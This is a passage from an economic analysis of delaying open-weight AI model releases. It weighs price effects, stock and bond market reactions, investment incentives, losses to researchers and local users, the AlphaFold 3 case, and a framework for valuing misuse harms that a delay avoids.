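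Demirer and colleagues found that the prices of most closed models never change after launch, and that new versions often start at their predecessor's price. If closed developers respond to open-weight rivals, they probably do so through the price of their next model or by releasing it sooner. Taboga reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 appeared, and that Opus 5 overtook K3 on a leading index of model ability. Some commentators think American laboratories hold back finished models so they can respond to rivals' releases in this way, but Taboga knows of no public evidence for this. If closed developers do consider open-weight rivals when they set launch prices, customers of a closed model launched just before an open release could pay a higher price for as long as they use that model.

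### What a price cut is worth

Nagle and Yue put the 2025 market for model access at $35.1 billion. Suppose an open-weight release leads closed developers to cut prices by 1 per cent on a quarter of that market, or about $8.8 billion of yearly spending. Customers then pay $88 million a year less for their existing use of these models. The developers lose the same $88 million, so this saving is a transfer that leaves total welfare unchanged.

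The welfare gain comes from new use. At an elasticity of 1.1, the 1 per cent cut raises use by 1.1 per cent, and this extra use is worth about $96 million to the customers. If half of the price is profit margin and half is computing cost, serving it costs about $48 million. Total welfare therefore rises by the other $48 million a year. Buyers end up $88 million better off and sellers about $40 million worse off, because profit on the new use makes up for part of what they lose. As an approximation,

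welfare gain = spending × price cut × elasticity × margin

The 50 per cent margin is an assumption. The elasticity is almost certainly too high for this purpose because it mainly reflects customers switching between hosts of the same model, and switching between sellers with the same margin adds nothing to total welfare. The relevant elasticity is that of total use, which is probably below one. The figures below show how much the result depends on the margin and the elasticity.

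| Elasticity of total use | Margin | Transfer to buyers per year | Welfare gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 50% | $88 million | $48 million |
| 0.5 | 50% | $88 million | $22 million |
| 1.1 | 20% | $88 million | $19 million |
| 0.5 | 20% | $88 million | $9 million |

Using the lower estimate of the 2025 market, $12.5 billion, reduces every dollar amount by almost two thirds. In the top row, a three-month delay of the price cut costs society about $12 million and lets sellers keep $22 million that would otherwise have gone to buyers. Adding the two together overstates the social loss almost threefold, because the $22 million is a transfer.

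The gain also shrinks as prices approach cost. According to the TSE article, the efficient price of a token equals the cost of processing it. If a price war pushes the price below that cost, customers value the extra use at less than it costs to provide, and total welfare falls.

### Whether closed developers have cut prices in response

No study has measured how much an open-weight release cuts prices. The closest attempt is Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which collected 62 prices of well-known models from 2020 to 2026 and looked for a date when the downward trend changed. For each candidate date, Du compared a single trend line through all the prices with separate lines for the prices before and after that date. Using two lines improved the fit most at 1 May 2024, with 16 prices before the break and 44 after it. Du concludes that better technology had been lowering prices and that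 competition then made them fall faster.

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight model, at $0.14 per million input tokens. OpenAI released GPT-4o the same month, offering the ability of the original GPT-4 for $5 instead of $30. A closed developer may cut its price because its own costs have fallen rather than in response to a rival. The two launches were also so close together that a break in the price trend can't be attributed to one or the other.

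The break itself is also less certain than Du reports. Du gives a probability of 0.5 per cent that a break this large would appear by chance, but that figure applies to a date chosen in advance, and Du searched for the date with the largest break. The usual correction for such a search requires a test statistic of roughly 5.9 for significance at the 5 per cent level, and Du's is 5.74. The sample also mixes expensive and cheap models, so the trend could change simply because developers began to sell more small models.

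Du's figures for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, have a similar weakness. These models cost 19 times as much as others at the end of 2024 and half as much as others in early 2025, which Du takes as evidence that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 had quickly eroded the premium. But the reasoning price for early 2025 was R1's own, $0.55. The next quarter's was that of OpenAI's o3, $10, which was 23 times the price of other models. R1 gave customers a cheap alternative, but these numbers don't show that closed developers charged less because of it.

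OpenAI launched o3-mini at $1.10 eleven days after R1, compared with $15 for o1. OpenAI could not have developed the model in eleven days, but it could have changed the price. Du writes that every major open release leads closed competitors to cut prices measurably, but reports no test of this. A proper test would compare the prices of closed models with and without a close open-weight substitute, before and after each release.

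### How financial markets reacted

Investors have a strong reason to work out how a release will change profits, so economists have also looked for its effects in financial markets. Taboga compared share prices around two Chinese releases, R1 in January 2025 and K3 in July 2026.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
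| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the largest losses. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs for R1, and investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. K3 was priced close to the leading closed models, so it gave investors no similar evidence of low costs. It was a new competitor for laboratories that sell little besides models, such as Z.ai and MiniMax. Alibaba also develops open-weight models, but its shares hardly moved, probably because it has a cloud business and many other sources of income.

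Taboga doesn't treat these falls as effects of the releases. Companies reported earnings during both periods, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The K3 figures are also of little use for valuing a delay in releasing weights. They end on 17 July, ten days before Moonshot published the weights, so they reflect the model's launch and at most an expectation that the weights would follow.

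Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied many more releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, from late 2022 to 2025. He measured how yields on US government bonds moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it. Relative to its trend, the 30-year yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference between the two is statistically clearer than the rise around open releases, which was not distinguishable from the normal trend in some checks.

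Neither the models' test scores nor the nationality of open-weight developers explains the pattern. But with 47 releases in about three years, an average trading day falls into roughly two of these periods, so Björkegren has to assume that the effects of overlapping releases simply add up. The release dates might also coincide with other news that moves bonds.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show whether open releases are good or bad for society. In theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect to be much richer, because they have less reason to save. They also rise when people expect a catastrophe that would make saving pointless. Björkegren offers a third possibility, that open weights lead more companies to borrow to build their own AI systems. His results for technology shares are too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations.

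Share prices are no better a measure of social gain or loss, because they reflect only the profits investors expect companies to earn. In the example of the 1 per cent price cut, sellers lose about $40 million a year. If investors expected this loss to last forever and discounted it at 5 per cent, the sellers' shares would lose about $800 million in value, while society would gain more than $950 million. The customers who gain are spread across the economy, and many have no shares that could rise.

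On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to a news report that Björkegren cites. If AI had come to need fewer chips, Nvidia's shareholders would have been poorer, but everyone who pays for computing would have saved money. In fact, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. A share price can also fall because investors expect fewer good products in future, which would be a loss to society, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which of these has happened.

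### Whether lower profits discourage investment

Estimates of the welfare gain from a price cut assume that companies would build the same models whether or not prices fell. Critics of open release argue that companies would not, because a company that expects to compete with free models has less reason to spend on training.

Suppose a laboratory can train a model for $500 million and expects to earn $520 million from it after running costs. If open-weight competition takes $40 million of that, the laboratory cancels the project. Society then loses everything users would have gained from the model, which could be far more than $40 million. If the laboratory had expected to earn $900 million, it would go ahead, and the $40 million would remain a transfer. The argument therefore depends on how many projects are close to breaking even, which nobody has measured.

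The effect on investment also depends on what developers expect. One unexpected two-week delay will hardly change anyone's training plans. A permanent rule that makes every open-weight developer wait six months might change them, since closed developers could count on six months of weaker competition after each launch.

A delay can also help to pay for an open-weight model, because the developer is the only seller until the weights are released. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, according to Taboga. At that rate, the eleven days before it released K3's weights brought in about $9 million, and six months would have brought in $150 million, before the cost of running the model. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which suggests that a long delay could cover a large part of the cost of training, although a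 short one adds little to a developer's income.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, asked why companies give models away. In their theory, openness attracts outside developers who adapt the model, and the owner learns from their work to build a better successor. They tested this on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, using monthly counts of the developers who built on each model between July 2023 and October 2025. The immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its estimated cost to the owner. They attribute the rest to the value owners expect from better models and more users later.

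By one study's estimate, 100 more outside developers raise the next model's score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the median score in the study's data is 0.17. The average model had 24 such developers. If a delay halved that number, the model's successor would score only 0.006 lower. For the most popular model in the data, which had 178, the same halving would lower the successor's score by about 0.045.

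Openness also attracts fewer additional developers as models improve. Jamison and Yu estimate that the effect disappears at a score of about 0.43, and the best model in their data scored 0.575. They suggest that the best models are too large for most people to run themselves, so customers use them through a cloud service even when the weights are open. This gives the owner of a leading model a reason to withhold its weights or delay their release, even if doing so harms others.

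However, these results are weak evidence on delay. Every model in the study already had public weights. The models differed in licence, information about training data and other aspects of openness, so the study can't be used to estimate what happens when a developer withholds the weights. Jamison and Yu also had no data on what openness costs an owner. They chose cost figures that made their economic model fit the owners' actual decisions, assuming a short-run benefit of 2.5 per adopter (in the model's own units). When they then estimated that benefit, they got 0.03. They tried repeating the calculation with the new figure, but the results did not converge. The split between short-run and long-run benefits could therefore change a good deal under other assumptions. The study also leaves out competition from closed models.

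### What decides the sign in theory

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, studied a rule that pushes developers towards openness. A developer owns a general model and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public). A specialist company then adapts the model, and the two bargain over the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of openness θ and charges a penalty p if the developer stays below it. The developer prefers to comply when

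p > θ × [a₀ + a₁(δ − ε − c)]

Here a₀ is the model's performance before the specialist adapts it, and a₁ is its performance afterwards. δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is its gain in reputation from an open one, and c is the cost of running the model, which openness shifts to the specialist. A developer with a strong model and a large share of the revenue gives up a lot by opening the model, so only a high penalty will persuade the developer to do so. A large gain in reputation or high running costs make openness more attractive.

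Who gains from an openness rule depends largely on the model's initial performance, a₀. If it is low, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model so much that there is more revenue to share. If it is high, the rule can still help the specialist, but at the developer's expense. If the penalty is too low for the level of openness required, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, and both companies lose. If both the penalty and the required openness are very high, the developer doesn't release the model at all.

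A compulsory delay instead reduces openness. In this theory, it would do little harm when applied to the strongest models, whose owners would keep them closed anyway, and more when applied to weaker models that specialists can improve. That would favour a rule limited to the most capable models. But Moonshot published K3, which was among the strongest models in the world, so the theory clearly omits some reasons for openness. It does not include rival developers or harm from misuse.

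It also can't show whether openness discourages training, because it takes the AI model's initial performance as given. Other theories differ on investment. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a company that adapts an open model may hold back its own work because later rivals could learn from it. Qiu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that partial openness can leave developers, specialists and consumers all worse off than no openness. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models customers who pay a developer to invest in safety. In that model, an open-weight alternative changes customers' fallback option but not the amount invested.

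The two theories differ in whether rivals learn from what a company does. One could measure part of this learning by giving otherwise similar newcomers different amounts of published material and comparing their costs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* proposes such a comparison. Every newcomer would start from the same model, but only some would receive the published scripts and test tools for adapting it.

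Events since R1 don't suggest that open weights have driven closed developers out. Taboga estimates that weekly use of the leading American laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter rose almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even as their share fell. But usage data can't rule out that investment would have been higher without open-weight competition.

### The claim that American delays help China

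The Manhattan Institute argues that companies can't plan around American open-weight releases, which are occasional and voluntary, so they build on Chinese models instead. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models had 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American models had 36.5 per cent. To reverse this, the institute proposes scheduled American releases in return for protection from antitrust law.

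An American delay that leaves someone with a worse model reduces that person's welfare, wherever they live. In the earlier example, the translation company loses $20 a month when it has to use a rival's model instead. Weaker security can make the loss larger. The institute cites a 2025 evaluation by a US government body, in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American closed models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. A company that chose DeepSeek because gpt-oss was late may therefore have taken on additional risk, though newer Chinese models may perform differently.

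A predictable release schedule would also save money. A company that doesn't know when an American model will arrive might spend $20,000 moving its software to a Chinese model and another $20,000 moving back. If it knew the American model was a month away, it could wait and pay for only one move.

The rest of the institute's claim is about national interest, because it wants American technology to be the foundation on which other countries build. If a customer in Brazil chooses an American model over an equally good Chinese one, any profit that moves from the Chinese developer to the American one is a transfer. A government that considers only its own residents may count that profit as a gain, but it cancels out in a worldwide total. A government may also reasonably want to avoid depending on a rival country in a crisis. Assessing that concern requires estimates of how likely such a crisis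 is and how much damage it would do, which market shares don't provide.

Market shares also overstate how much money goes to China. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller American companies host Chinese open-weight models, and customers pay the host. When one of these customers chooses Qwen because an American model is late, the hosting revenue can stay in the United States. The American developer mainly loses influence and whatever it would have learned from people adapting its model.

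It is also unclear how many users would switch models because of a delay, or for how long. The institute says that Chinese models win largely on price, and an American model released on time would not necessarily be cheaper. Users of hosted models also switch often. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February of that year. With such turnover, a developer is unlikely to lose users for good because of a delay of a few weeks. Repeated delays could do more lasting damage, because companies that have adapted several generations of Qwen will have staff, tools and test results suited to the next one.

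## Access: losses to research, local users and later innovation

Some people can't replace a delayed open-weight model with a hosted one. They include researchers who need the weights themselves, organisations with confidential data, people with poor connections or small budgets, and people in countries that a provider doesn't serve. Price comparisons mostly omit their losses, because someone who can't use a hosted model never pays for one. Some of them also produce research that others build on, so the loss to society from a delay can be larger than their own.

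### Who cannot switch to a hosted model

Whether a researcher studying language models needs the weights depends on what they want to learn, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026). A closed model is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, or to suggest solutions that someone can check independently. It is never enough for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers.

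Researchers can in principle test and compare closed models, but providers change their models, sometimes without notice, and add hidden instructions and filters that affect the answers. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

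A delay does a researcher little harm if an older open-weight model serves the purpose. Someone studying how models do arithmetic can probably use last year's model, but someone studying an ability that first appears in the new model can't start without it. One way to measure the loss is to ask laboratories which projects are on hold until the weights are released and what the staff do in the meantime. If a team costs $30,000 a month and its work is worth half as much while it waits, the loss is $15,000 a month. This assumes that research is worth what it costs, a cautious assumption for work that others will build on.

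Until a new model is released, a hospital that must keep patient records in-house has to keep using the best model it already runs. After the release, its staff could try both models on a sample of records and compare the time they save. If the new model saves 40 more hours a month at $50 an hour, each month of effective delay costs $2,000, minus any extra running costs. Some organisations that avoid hosted models could lawfully use one under a suitable contract, so the hospital's rules are worth checking first.

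For people with poor connections, the loss depends on how often they are offline. Suppose a rural clinic has a connection only half the time and would gain $300 a month from a model that always worked. Hosted access is worth $150 a month to the clinic, and a local copy is worth up to $150 more if the clinic has a computer that can run it.

That condition matters for everyone with a small budget. Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the chips needed to run DeepSeek V3 at $256,000 or more in early 2025, so few people could run it themselves when the weights came out. But DeepSeek also released small models trained to imitate its larger R1, and some of these run on a personal computer. Delaying a large model can therefore delay the small models that people make from it. Cheap hosting matters too. DeepSeek V3 cost $1.10 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5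 Sonnet. If hosts offered the random discounts suggested earlier to users with small budgets, the results would show how much use disappears at the higher price.

Users in a country that the provider doesn't serve get no benefit from hosted access, so delaying the open-weight release deprives them of whatever the new model would add over the best one already available there. The obvious way to measure this loss is to compare such countries with ones that the provider serves, although the comparison is easy to get wrong.

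### What half a million papers can show

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, linked 1,629 foundation models (large pre-trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) to 522,248 papers that cite them. They used a language model to classify each citation as background, use of the unmodified model, or customisation, which mostly means fine-tuning. They estimate that 60,500 papers used a foundation model in 2023 and that 20,700 customised one. Since 2019, 78 per cent of the models that scientists adopted have been open. Scientists customised the model in 40 per cent of open-model adoptions and 18 per cent of closed-model adoptions.

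Science clearly relies on open weights, but these percentages don't show how much research a delay would prevent. Open-weight models made up 48 per cent of the study's catalogue and restricted ones 8.6 per cent, while the rest were unreleased or poorly documented. About 85 per cent of the models known to be available in some form were therefore open. Scientists picking at random from the available models would have chosen open ones at least as often as they did.

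The customisation gap has a similar weakness. A chemist who plans to train a model on laboratory data will choose an open one because of that plan, and might choose another if its release were delayed. The comparison also mixes different kinds of model. Most of the models in scientific use analyse images, whereas much of the growth in closed models comes from very large language models, which often need no further training. A better test would follow models that changed from closed to open and compare customisation before and after, using models that stayed closed as a control.

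Use of closed models also grew by 423 per cent a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24 per cent for open ones. Closed-model use started from a low base, but many scientists evidently work without access to model weights.

Scientists typically use models that are three to six years old, but whether a delay of a few weeks affects them depends on when they start using a model. If most of them took three years to start, the delay would make no difference, because something better would usually have replaced the model by then. If they started on the day of release and continued at a steady rate for six years, the average age would also be three years, but a delay would take away the first weeks of use. Telling these cases apart would require knowing when each team first used the model.

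Trišović and colleagues also found that papers using models with ten times as many parameters had 20% more citations, after adjusting for year and field. They call this result suggestive, and it would be a poor basis for valuing lost access because well-funded teams can afford larger models and probably get more citations anyway.

### Later research after LLaMA

Habibi's study of Meta's LLaMA comes closer to measuring cause and effect, because it follows the same people before and after a release. Language-model researchers' activity on GitHub rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to a comparison group. Activity fell in the first week, perhaps because people were trying out the new model, then climbed for several weeks and levelled off.

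Habibi warns that causal claims are difficult because the field was unusually busy in early 2023 and he has no data on who used LLaMA. The researchers' activity was already rising somewhat relative to the comparison group before the release, although adjusting for this trend hardly changed the results. He says his aim is to show that a release can stimulate research, and he doesn't try to establish exactly how much.

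The headline percentages also make the increase look larger than it was. Habibi measured each person's activity relative to their own earlier average, so someone who went from one contribution a week to three counts the same as someone who went from twenty to sixty. In plain counts, the increase was about 0.8 contributions per person per week. Another of his regressions gives 1.133, which is probably a ratio. If so, total activity rose by about 13 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is a better starting point for valuing the research, although code changes have no fixed value and some of the extra work may have replaced work on other projects.

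Habibi also asks whether LLaMA merely replaced weaker open models or led researchers to do more work that others could build on. If it only replaced weaker models, a delay would have lost the benefits of the missed months. If each result makes the next one easier, a delay leaves the field behind until the model becomes obsolete. In the earlier example of a model with a two-year life, a half-year delay loses 26 per cent of the model's value in the first case and 44 per cent in the second. The loss would be smaller if researchers could catch up by working faster after the release.

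### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them, such as DNA and drugs. Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company, Isomorphic Labs, published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had come with code and weights, but for AlphaFold 3 the developers provided pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) and a free server for non-commercial use (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Addendum*).

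In a letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues complained that the server allowed only ten predictions a day and didn't accept new organic molecules of the kind chemists develop as drugs. They also said that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

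After more than 500 people had signed the protest, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* gives the release date as 11 November, 187 days after publication. The timing suggests that the protest shortened the delay. If so, the developers' original plan would have caused greater losses than the actual delay did.

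Other teams released similar models in the meantime. By 30 August, PaddleHelix, a team at Baidu, had released HelixFold3 for academic research and reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's for proteins, nucleic acids and conventional small molecules. On 9 September the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reports a success rate of 77 per cent on PoseBusters, a test of fitting small molecules to proteins, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Companies could use Chai-1 free on a website, but the weights were at first for non-commercial use only, according to the abstract of *Chai-1* (2024). Chai Discovery later put them under a licence that allows commercial use.

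In November, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* as the first open-source model with no restrictions on commercial use to match AlphaFold 3's reported accuracy.

The effective delay therefore differed between groups:

| Who was waiting | What ended the wait | Days after 8 May 2024 |
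| --- | --- | --- |
| Academics with a few ordinary structures to predict | AlphaFold 3 server | 0 |
| Academics studying new drug-like molecules | HelixFold3 or Chai-1 | About 114–124 |
| Companies that could use a website | Chai-1 | 124 |
| Academics who needed AlphaFold 3 itself | AlphaFold 3 weights | 187 |
| Companies that needed their own copy | Boltz-1 | About 195 |

At ten predictions a day, a laboratory could get 1,870 predictions from the server before the weights came out. A project that needed 500 predictions would have taken 50 days, but screening 100,000 pairs of proteins would have taken 27 years.

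Some losses were permanent. CASP16 was a 2024 contest in which teams predicted structures that had not yet been published. Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that during the contest AlphaFold 3 was available only through its server and only to non-commercial users. The November release came too late for teams that wanted to modify the model for the contest.

The substitutes also did not match AlphaFold 3 on every task. On FoldBench, a set of tests for such models, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.9 per cent of predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets, well ahead of the other models, according to *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*. A university group working on antibodies therefore probably faced the full 187-day delay, plus the time to get permission. In *AlphaFold 3*, the request form for the weights, Google DeepMind promises an answer within two to three business days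 where possible but leaves the decision to Google.

Companies still can't use AlphaFold 3's weights commercially. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study that ran the model on different kinds of chips, published its inputs, code and results but not the weights, which are available only from Google DeepMind. Companies can use Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, for free, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* reports that it is still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3. A drug company that needs the extra accuracy may still be waiting for a model it can use.

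Drug companies also want to train on their confidential data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported that five of them formed a group to train OpenFold3, another open alternative, on their own data without revealing it to one another. Companies can't train a model this way through a server that only returns predictions, however many it allows.

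The replacements cost money to build. To make Boltz-1, Wohlwend and colleagues began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its published description, and they estimate that AlphaFold 3's training took about four times as much computing as theirs. Some of this work duplicated DeepMind's and, like the copying of GPT-2, adds to the gross benefit loss. But they also published their training code and data, and found a way to correct physically impossible predictions. If DeepMind's restrictions prompted this work, these improvements are a benefit of the delay and reduce the net loss. MIT Jameel Clinic presented Boltz-1 as an answer to those restrictions. Even so, someone would probably have built a commercial alternative even if academics had received the weights in May, because the November release still excluded companies.

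Converting these waiting times into money would require the number of laboratories in each group and what each lost per month.

### Comparing regions with and without a release

The release of AlphaFold 3 is a poor way to measure the value of access to weights. Academics received the weights in November 2024 and companies did not, but Boltz-1 became available to both about eight days later, well before any difference in their research could appear.

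A licence that excludes a region could provide a longer comparison. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence withheld the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Europeans could still use the text-only models freely, as well as products that others had built with the multimodal models.

A **difference-in-differences** design compares the change in the excluded region with the change elsewhere:

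effect of exclusion = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

Suppose researchers count new projects per thousand developers each month. These figures are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image-model projects, US | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Image-model projects, EU | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Text-model projects, US | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Text-model projects, EU | 80 | 105 | +25 |

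The number of image-model projects per thousand developers rose by 12 less in the EU than in the US. This difference is the effect of the exclusion only if the number would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions, an assumption known as parallel trends. Text-model projects can be used to check this assumption, because Meta did not withhold its text models. Their number also rose by five less in the EU, which suggests that something else was slowing European developers down. Subtracting this five from the 12 leaves a loss of seven image-model projects per thousand developers, provided that whatever else was slowing developers down affected text and image projects equally.

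Several things could invalidate the estimate. If European and American developers were already diverging before September 2024, the later gap may be a continuation of the earlier one, so researchers should compare the two groups over many months before the release. A new European law or another company's decision to withhold image models from Europe would add to the gap if it came at the same time. If Europeans knew about the exclusion in advance, they may have changed their plans early, and the figures from before the release would already include part of the effect.

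Some European developers may also have ignored the licence. Suppose 30 per cent of American developers used the image models and 10 per cent of European developers used them despite the licence. The exclusion then reduced use by 20 percentage points rather than 30, and the loss of seven projects per thousand developers corresponds to 35 per thousand developers whom the exclusion kept from using the models.

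Effects that cross borders are harder to correct for. The gap between the regions overstates the loss if American firms started more projects because they won customers from European rivals that lacked the model. It understates the model's value if Europeans benefited from tools that Americans built with it, since a worldwide delay would have deprived Europeans of those tools too. The comparison also misses anything that changes equally in both regions, such as a worldwide fall in prices or a discovery that anyone can read about.

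The measured loss will be small if Europeans had a good substitute for the excluded models. That result would still be a fair estimate of the loss from one developer's delay, but it would be of little use for estimating the loss from a rule that delayed every open-weight image model. Because only one region was excluded, a chance event in Europe can also be mistaken for an effect of the exclusion, even with data on thousands of developers. The data are not hard to find. For his study of LLaMA, Habibi extracted researchers' countries from their GitHub profiles, and the same method could supply the counts for a regional comparison.

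### Whether losses to poorer users should count for more

Willingness to pay depends on income as well as need. A student who would benefit greatly from a model but can spare only $5 a month has a small consumer surplus by the usual measure. Some economists correct for this with **distributional weights**, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. A common formula is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

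where η (eta) expresses how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 0 every dollar counts the same. At η = 1, a dollar to someone with a tenth of the reference income counts ten times as much.

Suppose a delay costs 1,000 people with incomes of $50,000 a year $100 each, and 1,000 people with incomes of $5,000 a year $20 each. The unweighted loss is $120,000, of which the poorer users bear a sixth. With $50,000 as the reference income and η = 1, the poorer users' $20,000 counts as $200,000, which raises the total to $300,000 and their share to two thirds. At η = 0.5, the weighted total is about $163,000.

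The main objection to weighting is that there may be cheaper ways to help poor people. Suppose an earlier release would give poorer users $20,000 in benefits but cost richer users $100,000. If each dollar to the poorer users counts ten times as much, the release looks worthwhile, with a weighted benefit of $200,000 against a cost of $100,000. But if the richer users paid the poorer ones $30,000 to accept the delay, both groups would be better off than with the early release. This argument is strong if someone will make the payment, but weaker when the users live in different countries and no government taxes one group to help the other.

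The choice of η is also a moral judgement that market data cannot settle. An estimate should therefore give the unweighted loss first, then the weighted loss and the η used, so that readers can recalculate with another value. The same weights must apply to harms. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to steal $20 from someone who earns $5,000 a year, that loss also counts as $200.

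## Safety: valuing the harm that a delay avoids

The social cost of a delay is the gross benefit loss minus the harm that the delay avoids. This harm is harder to measure than lost use, because the worst harms that people fear from open weights have never happened. One published estimate of the harm from a particular class of models is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. That is at least 80 times the highest estimate of what users of open-weight models would have paid in 2025 to replace them, but the harm estimate depends on one person's judgement of a very small probability.

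### The expected-harm calculation

For each kind of harm,

harm avoided = added probability × size of harm × value per unit × effective delay

The added probability is the yearly chance of the harm if the developer releases the model, minus the yearly chance if it doesn't. The effective delay is the delay that attackers face, in years, which can differ from the delay that users face.

Suppose a release would raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack on a regional hospital network from 4 to 5 per cent. An attack would cancel 50,000 treatments, and each cancellation would cost the patient $2,000. The release would therefore add expected harm of 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million a year, so a six-month delay avoids $500,000. Using the full 5 per cent would give $2.5 million, which is five times too much because the 4 per cent risk exists without the model. For common harms such as fraud,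 the calculation uses the added number of incidents per year instead of the added probability.

Economists usually infer the value of preventing a death from what people pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death.

Estimates of rare harms are hard to check against experience. In the hospital example, there is a 90 per cent chance that the release causes no additional attack in ten years, so if none occurred, the developer would learn very little about whether the estimate was right.

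### Where the added probability comes from

The added probability is the marginal risk of a release. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
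5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Their summary of the work discusses a 2023 study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at what a malicious user could learn about dangerous pathogens from open models. The researchers recommended keeping weights from spreading, but did not check how much of the same information the user could find on the internet. When the research institute RAND and OpenAI each made that comparison, people with a language model did not do significantly better than people with only the internet.

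Those results are now old. Kapoor and colleagues warned that a low marginal risk at one time does not prove that the risk will stay low, and the evidence soon changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

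Kapoor and colleagues also used their framework to assess two threats, and found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, at least in early 2024, and a considerable one for fake sexual images of real people. But delaying a new image model would do little to prevent those images, because models that can produce them are already public and run on ordinary phones. The framework measures the risk that open models as a group add to that from closed models and older tools, whereas estimating the harm avoided by one delay requires measuring what the next model adds to everything already public. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or count the losses from not releasing a model.

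Comparing each model only with its latest rival can also understate the total risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose ten releases each raise the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.02 percentage points. Each developer would count 6,000 additional expected deaths a year, but the ten releases together add 60,000. The 6,000 figure is right for valuing one developer's delay, and the 60,000 figure for valuing a rule that covers all ten releases.

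### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

The estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year, mentioned earlier, comes from Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. He wrote it just after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons.

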